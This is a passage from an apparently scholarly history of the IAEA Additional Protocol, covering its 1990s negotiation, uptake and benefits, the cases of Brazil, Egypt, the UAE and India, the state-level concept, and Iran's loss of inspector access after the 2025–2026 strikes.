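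The committee found its answer in the phrase "every reasonable effort", which Germany and Japan had suggested in places and Britain proposed as a general solution. Mexico warned that it was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman replied that everyone understood it to mean a very serious effort. The committee used it selectively:

| Place or activity | Duty to report it | Duty to let inspectors in |
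|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site, or other place with declared nuclear material | Firm | Firm |
| Factory making listed equipment | Firm | Access or, if the state is unable to give it, every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means |
| Government-backed fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Firm | As for the factory |
| Private research, without nuclear material, on enrichment, reprocessing or the most sensitive waste | Every reasonable effort | As for the factory |
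| Other private fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, such as reactor design | None | For environmental sampling first, and a closer look if the results leave a question open; otherwise as for the factory |

A government can therefore explain that its law prevents it from forcing open a private laboratory, but it must then offer an alternative without delay, such as samples from an adjacent site. The Protocol does not define how much effort is reasonable. If the Agency remains unsatisfied, it can still request a special inspection under the older agreement and ultimately report the state to the Security Council.

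### Managed access and confidentiality

The separate accounting zones of the 1971 model were not enough to protect secrets once inspectors could ask to see any building on a site. The secretariat therefore added managed access to its second draft, allowing a state to withhold certain information from inspectors during a visit.

Most of the debate was about which information states could withhold from inspectors. The secretariat began with safety and commercial secrets. Belgium asked to add physical protection, meaning a site's defences against theft and attack. Australia said that these defences might be unusually strict in tense parts of the world, and that inspectors often did not need to know the details.

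Germany wanted to include knowledge that could help someone else build a bomb. It gave the example of centrifuge designs, which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in the late 1950s to keep classified. The committee accepted the Belgian and German additions. It rejected "national security" and "classified" information, because a state could apply these labels to almost anything.

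The final text allows managed access on three grounds: to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The state decides what is commercially sensitive, but the arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Greece wanted the text to specify that the Agency decides what is necessary. The chairman saw no need for this, since everyone already understood it that way.

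The United States said its arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union had shown that managed access could protect secrets and still give inspectors the assurance they needed. Under the Protocol, a state may tell the Agency in advance where it expects to ask for managed access. An early plan would have required states to do this. South Africa called that impractical, although the secretariat said it had worked easily in the field trials. The Protocol does not explain how a state and the Agency should agree on arrangements when inspectors give only two hours' notice.

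Managed access did not protect information that states had to declare. Rosenthal and colleagues know of no case in which the Agency had broken its existing duty of confidentiality, and Spain told the committee there had never been a problem. Governments still wanted stronger guarantees, because the Agency would soon hold much more information about their industries.

Japan asked for detailed rules like those in the confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor the Agency. Brazil argued for telling the Agency less because inspectors who talked after leaving their jobs would be hard to prosecute.

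Article 15 of the Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information, including conditions of employment for staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The committee took the secretariat's advice not to write the procedures into the Protocol, where they would be hard to update. A government that signed in 1997 therefore relied on rules that the board and the secretariat had yet to finish.

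### Reporting the manufacture and export of equipment

The Protocol requires states to report on some of the equipment used to process nuclear material, as well as on the material itself. This equipment reporting is the closest nuclear precedent for tracking AI chips. Governments agreed to much less than the secretariat had first requested.

In early 1992 the secretariat proposed that states with comprehensive agreements report their stocks, production, exports and imports of sensitive equipment, and that the Agency verify the reports. Japan opposed the whole plan. Canada objected to reporting production, and the United States to reporting both production and stocks. In 1993 the board adopted a voluntary scheme that covered only exports and imports, without verification. The scheme used the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of equipment, and the Group of 77 insisted on putting on record that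 this did not mean they approved of the suppliers' group, to which they did not belong.

The secretariat tried again to include manufacturing in the Protocol. The final text lists 15 activities that a state must declare, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, building hot cells and machining graphite for reactors. The secretariat wanted to know each factory's yearly output and approximate capacity. The United States supported this because a large gap between the two might suggest secret production. Belgium said firms would be reluctant to disclose their output, and Brazil thought states should be able to withhold it. Germany argued that rough estimates would be enough. The committee asked only for the "scale of operations" at each location and did not define the term.

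It also left out three materials with both civil and military uses: beryllium, boron-10 and tritium. Tritium was the most disputed. Austria and Australia wanted to list the plants that recover it, since tritium is essential to hydrogen bombs and can make a simpler fission bomb more powerful. Japan replied that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, which safeguards were supposed to prevent. The secretariat made a strong case for all three but gave way, and the chairman could only encourage states to report them voluntarily.

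For exports, the committee adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The exporting state must tell the Agency what it has sold, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. China had wanted reports of all actual imports as well, but importing states have to confirm a delivery only if the Agency asks.

If a country reports selling centrifuge parts to a factory abroad, the Agency can ask the importing government whether they arrived. If the two accounts differ, the Agency can ask to visit the factory. But if they agree and the factory later moves the parts to another town, the rule on exports does not require anyone to report the move. Austria wanted importers to report how and where they used the equipment, but the committee did not adopt this. A chip that regularly transmitted its location would give an inspector considerably more information than these reports do.

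Equipment changes, so the committee also had to decide who could add items to the lists. Spain wanted changes to require approval from both the board and the General Conference, where all IAEA members have a seat. Egypt wanted each state to approve any change that applied to it, and Finland suggested letting states opt out. Under the final text, the board decides after hearing from a group of experts that any member state may join, and the change binds all parties four months later. This was a large concession by states that are not always on the board, because they agreed to report on equipment that was not yet on the lists.

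### What the nuclear-weapon states offered

The states that would have to accept these measures wanted to know what the five nuclear-weapon states would accept. The secretariat had written its drafts only for countries with comprehensive agreements, but Argentina, Brazil, Germany and Greece proposed a title that could apply to any state with a safeguards agreement. In October 1996 the nuclear-weapon states joined India in opposing the change. Russia said that monitoring the vast number of nuclear facilities in the five countries would be far too expensive.

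Spain gave the best technical argument for including them. It accepted that the Agency could look for forbidden activities only in countries that had placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. But it argued that detecting those activities would require help from other states, such as an exporter that knew what it had sold and to whom.

On 20 January 1997 the chairman announced that the five nuclear-weapon states were discussing which measures they would adopt and how to ensure that their commitments and those of the non-nuclear-weapon states would "proceed with a certain degree of parallelism". Each of the five would tell the board its position before the vote on the Protocol. Japan, supported by Germany, stressed that this promise was important to it. Rosenthal and colleagues think the board could not have reached a consensus without the five states' commitments.

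The five nuclear-weapon states were less flexible about the text. Britain presented a paragraph they had agreed among themselves, and the United States warned that attempts to improve on it would fail. The paragraph let each of the five choose the measures it considered useful and consistent with its duty not to help others obtain nuclear weapons. Australia wanted them to consult the Agency before choosing. China and Russia objected, and the chairman removed the requirement, which disappointed Japan.

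The five made their statements on 15 May 1997:

| State | What it offered | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The whole Protocol, in legally binding form, except where information or places had "direct national security significance" | Yes, with the same exception |
| Britain and France | Legally binding measures for activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states, and help with efficiency, such as visas for inspectors | Yes |
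| Russia and China | Similar measures for activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states | No |

The American offer came closest to equal treatment, though the United States would decide for itself what to exclude. The other four nuclear-weapon states offered information that could help the Agency check on non-nuclear-weapon states. This did little to equalise the burden, because a German company would still have to open its site to inspectors when a Chinese competitor would not.

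Japan and Germany had used their leverage well by getting all five positions on record before the vote. Rosenthal and colleagues read that record as obliging the five to conclude their protocols somewhat in parallel, but it set no deadline.

### Objections from outside and inside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Cuba were outside the NPT and had only item-specific safeguards. They argued that the committee was supposed to write a protocol for countries with comprehensive agreements and should not extend it to them. About three-quarters of what they said in the committee concerned this point. Germany assured them that nobody wanted to force them to make the same sacrifices as treaty members, and that the aim was to get their help in improving the whole system.

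The majority kept a paragraph inviting such states to negotiate protocols if they "are prepared to accept" some of the measures. India wanted to delete the paragraph, but when Egypt, Syria and Jordan tried to remove the words "that are prepared", India had to defend them because they made acceptance voluntary. All the participating states with only item-specific agreements then put on record that the Protocol did not apply to them. Israel, which was in the same position, told the board it would nevertheless see whether any of the measures might be relevant.

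Egypt, Syria and Algeria complained instead that safeguards covered too little in other countries. Egypt proposed a preamble calling for safeguards to apply "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". It also got the committee to record in its report that a number of delegations had called on states with only item-specific agreements to negotiate protocols. Israel was the obvious case in Egypt's region, since it had stayed out of the NPT despite the 1995 Middle East resolution.

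The three wanted more limits on inspection in their own countries. They asked for longer notice and a say over new inspection techniques, and they supported Egypt's wording on sovereignty. Their proposals on notice contradicted agreements they had already signed, but they had grounds for objecting. They were being asked to accept a second layer of inspection while a neighbour with unsafeguarded plants could decline all of it. The committee could not have fixed that, because it had no power over a state that had never joined the treaty.

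### Whether states had to sign

No delegation proposed an obligation to join the Protocol, and the committee never debated one. The Spanish delegate came closest, remarking that all states with safeguards agreements "could - and should" contribute. The Protocol's foreword still sounds like it imposes a duty, because it describes the text as the standard for protocols "that are to be concluded" by states with comprehensive agreements. An earlier draft had described the text as designed for states "willing to" strengthen safeguards. The committee changed "willing to" to "in order to" at the suggestion of Algeria, which gave no reason. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that any implied obligation is "at most ambiguous".

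Other evidence suggests more clearly that states could choose whether to join the Protocol. In 1995 France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the existing agreements would need an "explicit and voluntary commitment" from each state. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's assistant director general for external relations, told the committee in January 1997 that the article linking the Protocol to older agreements did not settle whether a state had a legal duty to join, which depended on commitments the state had made elsewhere. After the board's vote, the director general wrote to states with safeguards agreements, and the IAEA describes these letters as an invitation.

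The Protocol therefore did not oblige any state to sign, and a state with a comprehensive agreement could refuse it altogether.

Unlike the reactor sales of the 1950s and the treaty of 1968, the Additional Protocol offered no new fuel, equipment or know-how in return. Negotiators did win limits on the burden it imposed and better protection for secrets. A government that worried about secret programmes next door had a good reason to sign if its neighbours would too. But the text gave little reason to sign to a government more worried about Israel, or about being refused enrichment technology, which would need reasons from elsewhere.

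## 1997 to 2015: who accepted the Additional Protocol, who refused, and what each received

Australia brought the first Additional Protocol into force in December 1997, seven months after the IAEA's board approved the model text. Few governments followed quickly. Japan's protocol took effect at the end of 1999 and Canada's in 2000. The protocols of all fifteen European Union members took effect on 30 April 2004, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024).

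States then adopted the Protocol faster. *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), a working paper by 47 governments and the European Union for the Preparatory Committee for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, gives 66 states with a Protocol in force in May 2005 and 101 in June 2010. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives 144 for 30 June 2025, when another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol. After Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026) put the number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol at 140. The five nuclear-weapon states and India also have Protocols, which brings the total to 146.

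Japan and Germany had wanted the nuclear-weapon states to keep pace with other states. China's Protocol took effect in 2002 and those of Britain and France in 2004, but Russia's did not take effect until 2007, and the American one until January 2009.

Many of the other members had little to inspect. In mid-2025, 99 states had a "small quantities protocol", which spares a country with little or no nuclear material most routine safeguards work. To join the Additional Protocol, such a country had to pass some legislation and do some paperwork. The 2025 working paper suggests that some of the states still outside the Protocol lack the necessary laws, trained staff or coordination between ministries. Most are probably not staying out in protest. In October 2024 the James Martin Center listed only twelve states with significant nuclear activities and no Protocol in force. Eight of them, including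 Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, had not begun to negotiate one.

The first declaration could be awkward for a state with a large nuclear industry. In 2004, while preparing its declaration, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. It had not reported either experiment. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

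### Fewer inspections after a "broader conclusion"

The one reward the IAEA could offer a state for signing was to inspect it less.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, the Agency normally concludes each year that a state's declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Once a Protocol is in force, the Agency can also look for undeclared material and activities. It compares the state's declarations with satellite images, trade records and what inspectors find on complementary access visits. If it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

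That finding means inspectors need to visit less often. If the Agency is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, for example, it can check spent fuel about once a year instead of every three months. The Agency calls this arrangement "integrated safeguards".

Canada publishes figures on what it gained from the conclusion. Its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), and its nuclear companies put in five years of "intensive effort" to earn it, and Canada received it in 2005. Burton's *A Canadian Perspective on the IAEA's State-level Concept* (2014) reports that inspectors made 57 complementary access visits in those years. CNSC's *Non-proliferation* reports that routine inspection then fell by about two-thirds, from 1,337 person-days in 2004 to 458 in 2014, and has risen modestly since.

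The comparison probably overstates the reward a little, because the 2004 figure was an all-time high, recorded while the Agency was still deciding whether to trust Canada's declarations. Canada still receives the third most inspection of any state, according to *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024), because some of its plants are the largest under safeguards anywhere. But Canada was a fairly easy case because it neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses fuel.

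The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Japan in June 2004, and that September Japan became the first country with an extensive nuclear industry to move to integrated safeguards, according to Nagatani, Asano and colleagues. The change began with ordinary power reactors and took longer at the Tokai plutonium plants, which included the reprocessing plant that Carter had tried to keep closed.

*The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, describes the terms that the IAEA began testing at Tokai in 2008. Instruments measure nearly all the material moved between parts of the site and send the data to IAEA offices. Operators report their stocks weekly or monthly, far more often than before. Inspectors may arrive at any part of the site with about two hours' notice, and the IAEA expected to make 30 to 36 of these random inspections a year. In return, the Japanese government's inspectors,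 who accompany the IAEA's, spent about 30 percent fewer person-days there, though two of them had to stand by for the next surprise visit. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the reduction for the IAEA might be similar but had no figure for it.

Japan therefore received fewer inspections, but in return it had to supply a steady flow of data and accept less warning before visits. This was close to the statistical system that Ryukichi Imai had asked for in 1971 to replace frequent visits. A company that minds interruptions more than disclosure would like these terms, but one that worries mostly about secrets might prefer the old system, with more frequent visits that it could prepare for.

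Only about half of the states that accepted the Protocol have earned this treatment. The European Union told the IAEA's board that the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others. The total for 2024 was also 75, and 71 of those states were under integrated safeguards, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The IAEA decides again every year. Japan has received the conclusion each year since 2004, but Ukraine has gone without it because the IAEA cannot verify some of the material that Ukraine declared before the war, a problem outside Ukraine's control.

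The sponsors of the 2025 working paper hardly mention lighter inspection as a reason to join. They say a state benefits because others can be more confident it is keeping its promises, and they count the saved inspection effort as a benefit to the IAEA. That is realistic for many members, since a country with no reactors cannot gain much from fewer reactor inspections.

### Brazil's screens and the agency it shares with Argentina

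Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. In 2004 it was preparing to start a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges its navy had developed. IAEA inspectors visiting the plant found panels around the centrifuges. Brazil said the design was a trade secret and that inspectors could do their job by measuring the uranium going in and coming out.

Since 1983, operators of centrifuge plants in Western Europe and Japan had let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make weapon-grade uranium. Brazil asked for more secrecy than those plants had. Some critics suspected Brazil of hiding a copied European design or parts bought on the black market, though nobody proved either.

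Brazil and the IAEA settled late in 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around them. The IAEA accepted this as enough to verify the plant, which opened in 2006. The Additional Protocol already had formal rules for managed access, but Brazil had not signed it and got a similar result by negotiating over a single plant.

Brazil has refused the Protocol ever since. In its defence strategy of December 2008, the government declared that Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. The navy was also working on a nuclear-powered submarine, and the Protocol would have brought inspectors closer to that programme. It is hard to tell which reason mattered more. The disarmament condition is unlikely to be met soon, which suits a government that prefers not to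 sign.

Brazil could also say that it already had a second set of inspectors. In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina had both built enrichment plants outside safeguards, and each worried about what the other was doing. Their presidents began visiting each other's plants, and in 1991 the two governments founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A four-party agreement signed the same year brought in the IAEA and put all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards, before either had joined the NPT.

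ABACC resembles Euratom's arrangement but is much smaller and has a clearer purpose, because each country's inspectors come from the neighbour that had most reason to worry. It gives each government assurance about the other without a one-sided burden. Its inspectors lack the Protocol's right to visit places that hold no declared nuclear material, so they would have the same trouble as the IAEA's in finding a secret workshop.

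The Nuclear Suppliers Group nevertheless accepted ABACC as a substitute for the Additional Protocol, at least for the time being. In June 2011 the group replaced its promise of "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology with a list of conditions. A buyer must be an NPT member in good standing with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It must also have an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be carrying out safeguards with the IAEA that include a regional accounting arrangement approved by its board. Only Brazil and Argentina, through ABACC, qualified under that alternative.

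Brazil and Argentina were both members of the group, which decides by consensus, so they could have blocked a rule that shut them out. Mohamed Shaker's complaint that buyers had no part in decisions affecting their development therefore did not apply to them, though other states without a Protocol had no veto. The concession did not oblige anyone to sell Brazil anything, and Brazil already had its own centrifuges, so the main benefit was avoiding a formal judgement that the two countries were less trustworthy customers.

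### Egypt waits for Israel

Egypt has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but refuses the Protocol. The James Martin Center reports that Egypt and some of its neighbours will take on no further non-proliferation duties until Israel joins the NPT, the region agrees on a nuclear-weapon-free zone, or both.

Refusing the Additional Protocol was almost the only leverage Egypt had left. It had signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981, and in 1995 it let the treaty become permanent in return for a resolution on the Middle East that nobody carried out. Egypt could not take back its consent to the extension, but signing the new protocol was voluntary.

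The leverage achieved little. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed that all the states of the Middle East should attend a conference in 2012 on making the region a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States announced in November 2012 that the conference would not take place on time, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest the following April. The 2015 Review Conference broke down over the proposed zone.

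In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egyptian scientists had carried out small experiments with uranium and thorium that the government had not declared, which gave inspectors a practical reason to want more access. Egypt attributed this to confusion about what it had to report and corrected its records. Without a Protocol, the Agency cannot draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Egypt remains in peaceful use.

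Egypt refused the Additional Protocol and still found a supplier for a nuclear power station. In November 2015 Russia agreed to build four large reactors at El Dabaa and to lend Egypt $25 billion towards them, without asking it to accept the protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement for ordinary reactors, so each exporter could decide whether to ask for more.

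### The United Arab Emirates gives up enrichment

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, offered more than the rules required. In April 2008, before it had a nuclear industry, it announced that it would accept the Additional Protocol and would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its own soil. It wanted reactors soon because its demand for electricity was growing fast.

The UAE's 123 agreement with the United States, signed in May 2009, made the announcement legally binding. The UAE promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory or do any related work there. The United States could end the cooperation if the UAE broke this promise, and would license no exports until the Protocol was in force. American officials later called these terms the "gold standard".

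In return, the UAE obtained access to American technology and an unusual clause protecting it against better terms for its neighbours. If the United States grants any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East a more favourable agreement, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own to match, though the amendment is not automatic. The clause addresses a risk that earlier customers had carried, that of accepting strict conditions and then seeing a tougher negotiator get looser ones. American talks with Saudi Arabia would later test the clause.

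In December 2009 the UAE awarded a South Korean consortium a contract of about $20 billion for four reactors at Barakah, over French and American-Japanese bids. The design contained American technology, so the UAE still needed its agreement with Washington. The UAE's Additional Protocol took effect in December 2010, construction began in 2012, and all four reactors were operating by 2024.

The UAE gave up something worth rather little to it at the time, because enrichment is uneconomic for a country with four reactors and it could buy fuel from several foreign companies. Goodman sets out the suppliers' case that a dependable fuel market spares a state the expense and technical difficulty of enriching for itself, and the UAE evidently agreed. Several other governments could have made the same calculation but refused to make a binding commitment. Vietnam's agreement with the United States,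 signed in 2014, only records in its preamble an intention to rely on the international market for fuel, and Jordan would not accept the UAE's terms. They objected to giving up a right permanently, whether or not they ever expected to use it.

### India is exempted

By the time the UAE signed, the exporters had agreed to let India buy most of what they sell to treaty members. India had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and still refused the full-scope safeguards that the exporters had required of new customers since 1992.

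In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a deal under which India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and place the civil ones under permanent safeguards. India's plan of March 2006 classed 14 of its 22 reactors, finished or under construction, as civil. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the deal added eight more. India kept its other eight reactors and its prototype fast breeder outside safeguards, and it alone would decide whether future reactors were civil.

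Because of its experience with Tarapur, India also insisted on American support for building up a fuel reserve. Its new agreement with the IAEA mentions "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop, but does not explain what they would be. No earlier buyer had obtained such an acknowledgement that safeguards were linked to continued supply, though its legal effect is open to dispute.

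The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to approve the exemption by consensus. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted it to lapse if India tested another weapon and to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology. On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated that India would keep its moratorium on testing and would not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. The objectors gave way the next day under strong American pressure, and the exemption contained no automatic penalty for a test.

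Supporters of the deal said that India would never join the NPT as a country without weapons, and that thirty years of refusing to trade with it had not changed this. They preferred to put more of its reactors under inspection and bind it to the exporters' rules. India, unlike people in Pakistan, had not sold bomb technology to others. It also needed electricity, and more nuclear power would mean burning less coal. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the IAEA's director general, backed the deal. Washington also wanted to draw India closer as a counterweight to China.

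Opponents answered that the exemption rewarded refusal. A treaty member had to renounce the bomb and open every plant to inspectors to buy a reactor, while India could buy one and still keep its arsenal and bar inspectors from its military plants. In 1995 the treaty's members had declared that new customers should accept full-scope safeguards, and the exporters were now waiving that condition for the state whose actions had done most to prompt such rules. Critics also warned that India, which was short of uranium, could import fuel for its civil reactors and use more of its own uranium to make plutonium for weapons.

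India's additional commitments to the IAEA were modest. Its Additional Protocol, in force since July 2014, requires it to report nuclear-related exports but not its research, imports or uranium mines, according to the James Martin Center. It also does not give inspectors complementary access.

The table compares what the four states had accepted by the end of 2015 with what they could buy.

| State | Inspection | Enrichment and reprocessing | Reactors from abroad |
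|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | All nuclear material, and the Protocol | Renounced both | Four South Korean reactors under construction |
| Brazil | All nuclear material, shared between ABACC and the IAEA | Enriches uranium | Two running, one American and one German |
| Egypt | All nuclear material | Has no commercial plants but keeps the option | Agreement with Russia for four |
| India | Civil plants it selected, and a thin Protocol | Does both, largely outside safeguards | One Russian reactor completed, a second under construction and more planned |

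All four found a seller. The charge that India's exemption rewarded refusal is therefore fair as far as reactors and fuel go, and Egypt's case suggests that a country did not lose very much by refusing the Protocol. But India had spent more than thirty years largely cut off from nuclear trade, and when the exemption came, its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. It then bought uranium from Russia, France and Kazakhstan, but by 2015 no American company had begun to build a reactor there, mainly because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents. In 2011 the exporters also reserved enrichment and reprocessing technology for NPT members, which India regarded as taking back part of the exemption.

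No member left the treaty in protest. Few could have followed India's example, since that would have meant building a bomb first and enduring decades of restrictions. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it, though China kept selling it reactors. But India's exemption damaged the argument exporters had used since the 1970s, that their conditions applied equally to all buyers.

### The dispute over judging each state separately

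From 2012 the IAEA's own methods drew a similar complaint about unequal treatment. The Agency had long used standard criteria for inspecting each type of plant, so inspectors followed much the same routine at identical reactors in different countries. Under the "state-level concept", the Agency would instead design an approach for each country as a whole. It had done this since the early 2000s for states with the broader conclusion, including Canada, and now planned to do it for all states.

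Some governments objected at a board meeting in 2012, and that year's General Conference asked the secretariat to explain the changes. Russia led the critics, and Argentina, Brazil and Iran shared some of its doubts. The critics feared that the secretariat would inspect countries based on their reputation or on intelligence from their rivals. They also asked what authority it had to change the system, since the board had never approved the concept as a whole. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia had little to fear from inspectors, but it may have been concerned about its customers or about American influence over the Agency's view of Iran.

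The argument turned on six "state-specific factors", which Burton, an adviser at Canada's regulator, paraphrases as follows:

1. the type of safeguards agreement in force, and the conclusions the IAEA has drawn under it
2. the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related capabilities
3. the technical competence of its national or regional accounting system
4. whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections and remote monitoring
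5. the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the Agency
6. the Agency's past experience of inspecting there

An outsider can check some of these factors, such as whether a country has an enrichment plant, but cooperation is more a matter of opinion. Burton's examples for Canada include answering questions promptly, granting visas on time and letting plants send data straight to the Agency. A government that did only what its agreement required might look less cooperative by this measure. Because the type of agreement also counts, a state that declined the Protocol, as it was entitled to, could expect heavier inspection than one that had signed it and earned the broader conclusion.

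Burton defended the change as a better way to avoid discrimination. The old criteria treated all states the same, he said, while the new approach would treat them fairly by taking each state's situation and record into account. It would also save money. The Agency had more plants to inspect every year with no real growth in its budget, and most states were keeping their promises. But Burton was speaking for a country that had done well under the system. For a government that expected a worse assessment, whether the approach was fair would depend on who made the assessment.

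The secretariat produced a paper in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014, after seven technical meetings open to all members. It assured members that only objective factors would count and that the concept gave it no new rights. The General Conference adopted a resolution by consensus in September 2014. Burton took this as proof of wide acceptance, but listed the conditions that the Agency stay within its existing legal powers, consult closely with the states concerned and keep the board informed.

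The IAEA has since tried to leave less to its staff's judgement. Its analysts identify every route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take, using standard times that experts from member states helped to set. They class a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if two to five, and long-term if five or more. The IAEA inspects more heavily for routes that are short or involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. It says this allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

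Using common criteria partly answers the Russian objection, because it makes it harder to rate a country worse for its politics. But a state with centrifuges will still get more attention than one without them, however good its record, and Brazil would notice that inequality. By June 2025 the Agency had approaches of this kind for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. It expected the number of visits to stay the same or fall for almost all of them.

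Canada had argued for tailoring safeguards to each state, but found that this could also add to its obligations. CNSC's *Implementation of the Revised State Level Approach for Safeguards in Canada* (2023) lists a return to annual checks of the physical inventory, extra cameras at power stations and detectors on the vehicles that move spent fuel. Operators complained about the cost, the safety of moving fuel more often and engineering work that could take years. The Agency changed some of its plans in response, but the safeguards agreement gave Canada no right to keep its lighter inspections, which had always depended on the Agency's judgement of what it needed to check.

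The IAEA is still adapting the new method for states that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt are in this group, so they do not yet know how much inspection they will face under the method.

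## 2015 to 2026: Iran is bombed under safeguards, Saudi Arabia gets a deal without the Protocol

In July 2015 Iran accepted more inspection than the Additional Protocol requires, in return for sanctions relief. Ten years later, Israel and the United States bombed plants that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Saudi Arabia refused the Protocol throughout more than a decade of talks with Washington, but still got a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026.

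### What Iran accepted, and how the deal came apart

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. It hid enrichment work from the IAEA for years, until an Iranian opposition group exposed a plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran also had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran maintains its programme is peaceful. The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006.

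Iran made the 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, keep only a small stock of enriched uranium and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. It also applied the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified, and accepted several measures that went beyond the Protocol, including letting inspectors follow uranium from the mine for 25 years and watch the manufacture of centrifuge rotors for 20.

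The deal also addressed a weakness in the Protocol, which sets no deadline for settling a dispute over a visit. If Iran and the Agency disagreed about access to an undeclared place, a commission of the eight parties could decide what Iran had to do, and the process could take no longer than 24 days. The commission needed five votes to decide, which the United States and the Europeans had between them.

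Sanctions relief began in January 2016. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The European governments stayed in, but few of their companies would risk American penalties by trading with Iran.

Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. It enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol and the deal's additional monitoring, so the Agency gradually lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

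Iran broke the 2015 deal by enriching uranium to 60 percent, but this did not break its safeguards agreement, which sets no limit on enrichment as long as inspectors can account for the uranium. Hiding nuclear material did break that agreement. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and the IAEA did not find Iran's explanations credible. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

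### The attacks and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Just before Israel attacked, Iran had told the Agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day of Israel's attack but had to cancel. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

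The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites were hit in this war too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. The only Iranian plant they had inspected since June 2025 was the power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

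The most worrying gap is in checks on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. IAEA guidelines call for verifying such material every month, but inspectors had been unable to do so for 17 months. The IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran would have enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

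Iran told the Agency that inspection talks could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear plants again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the Agency to keep what it knew confidential. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation".

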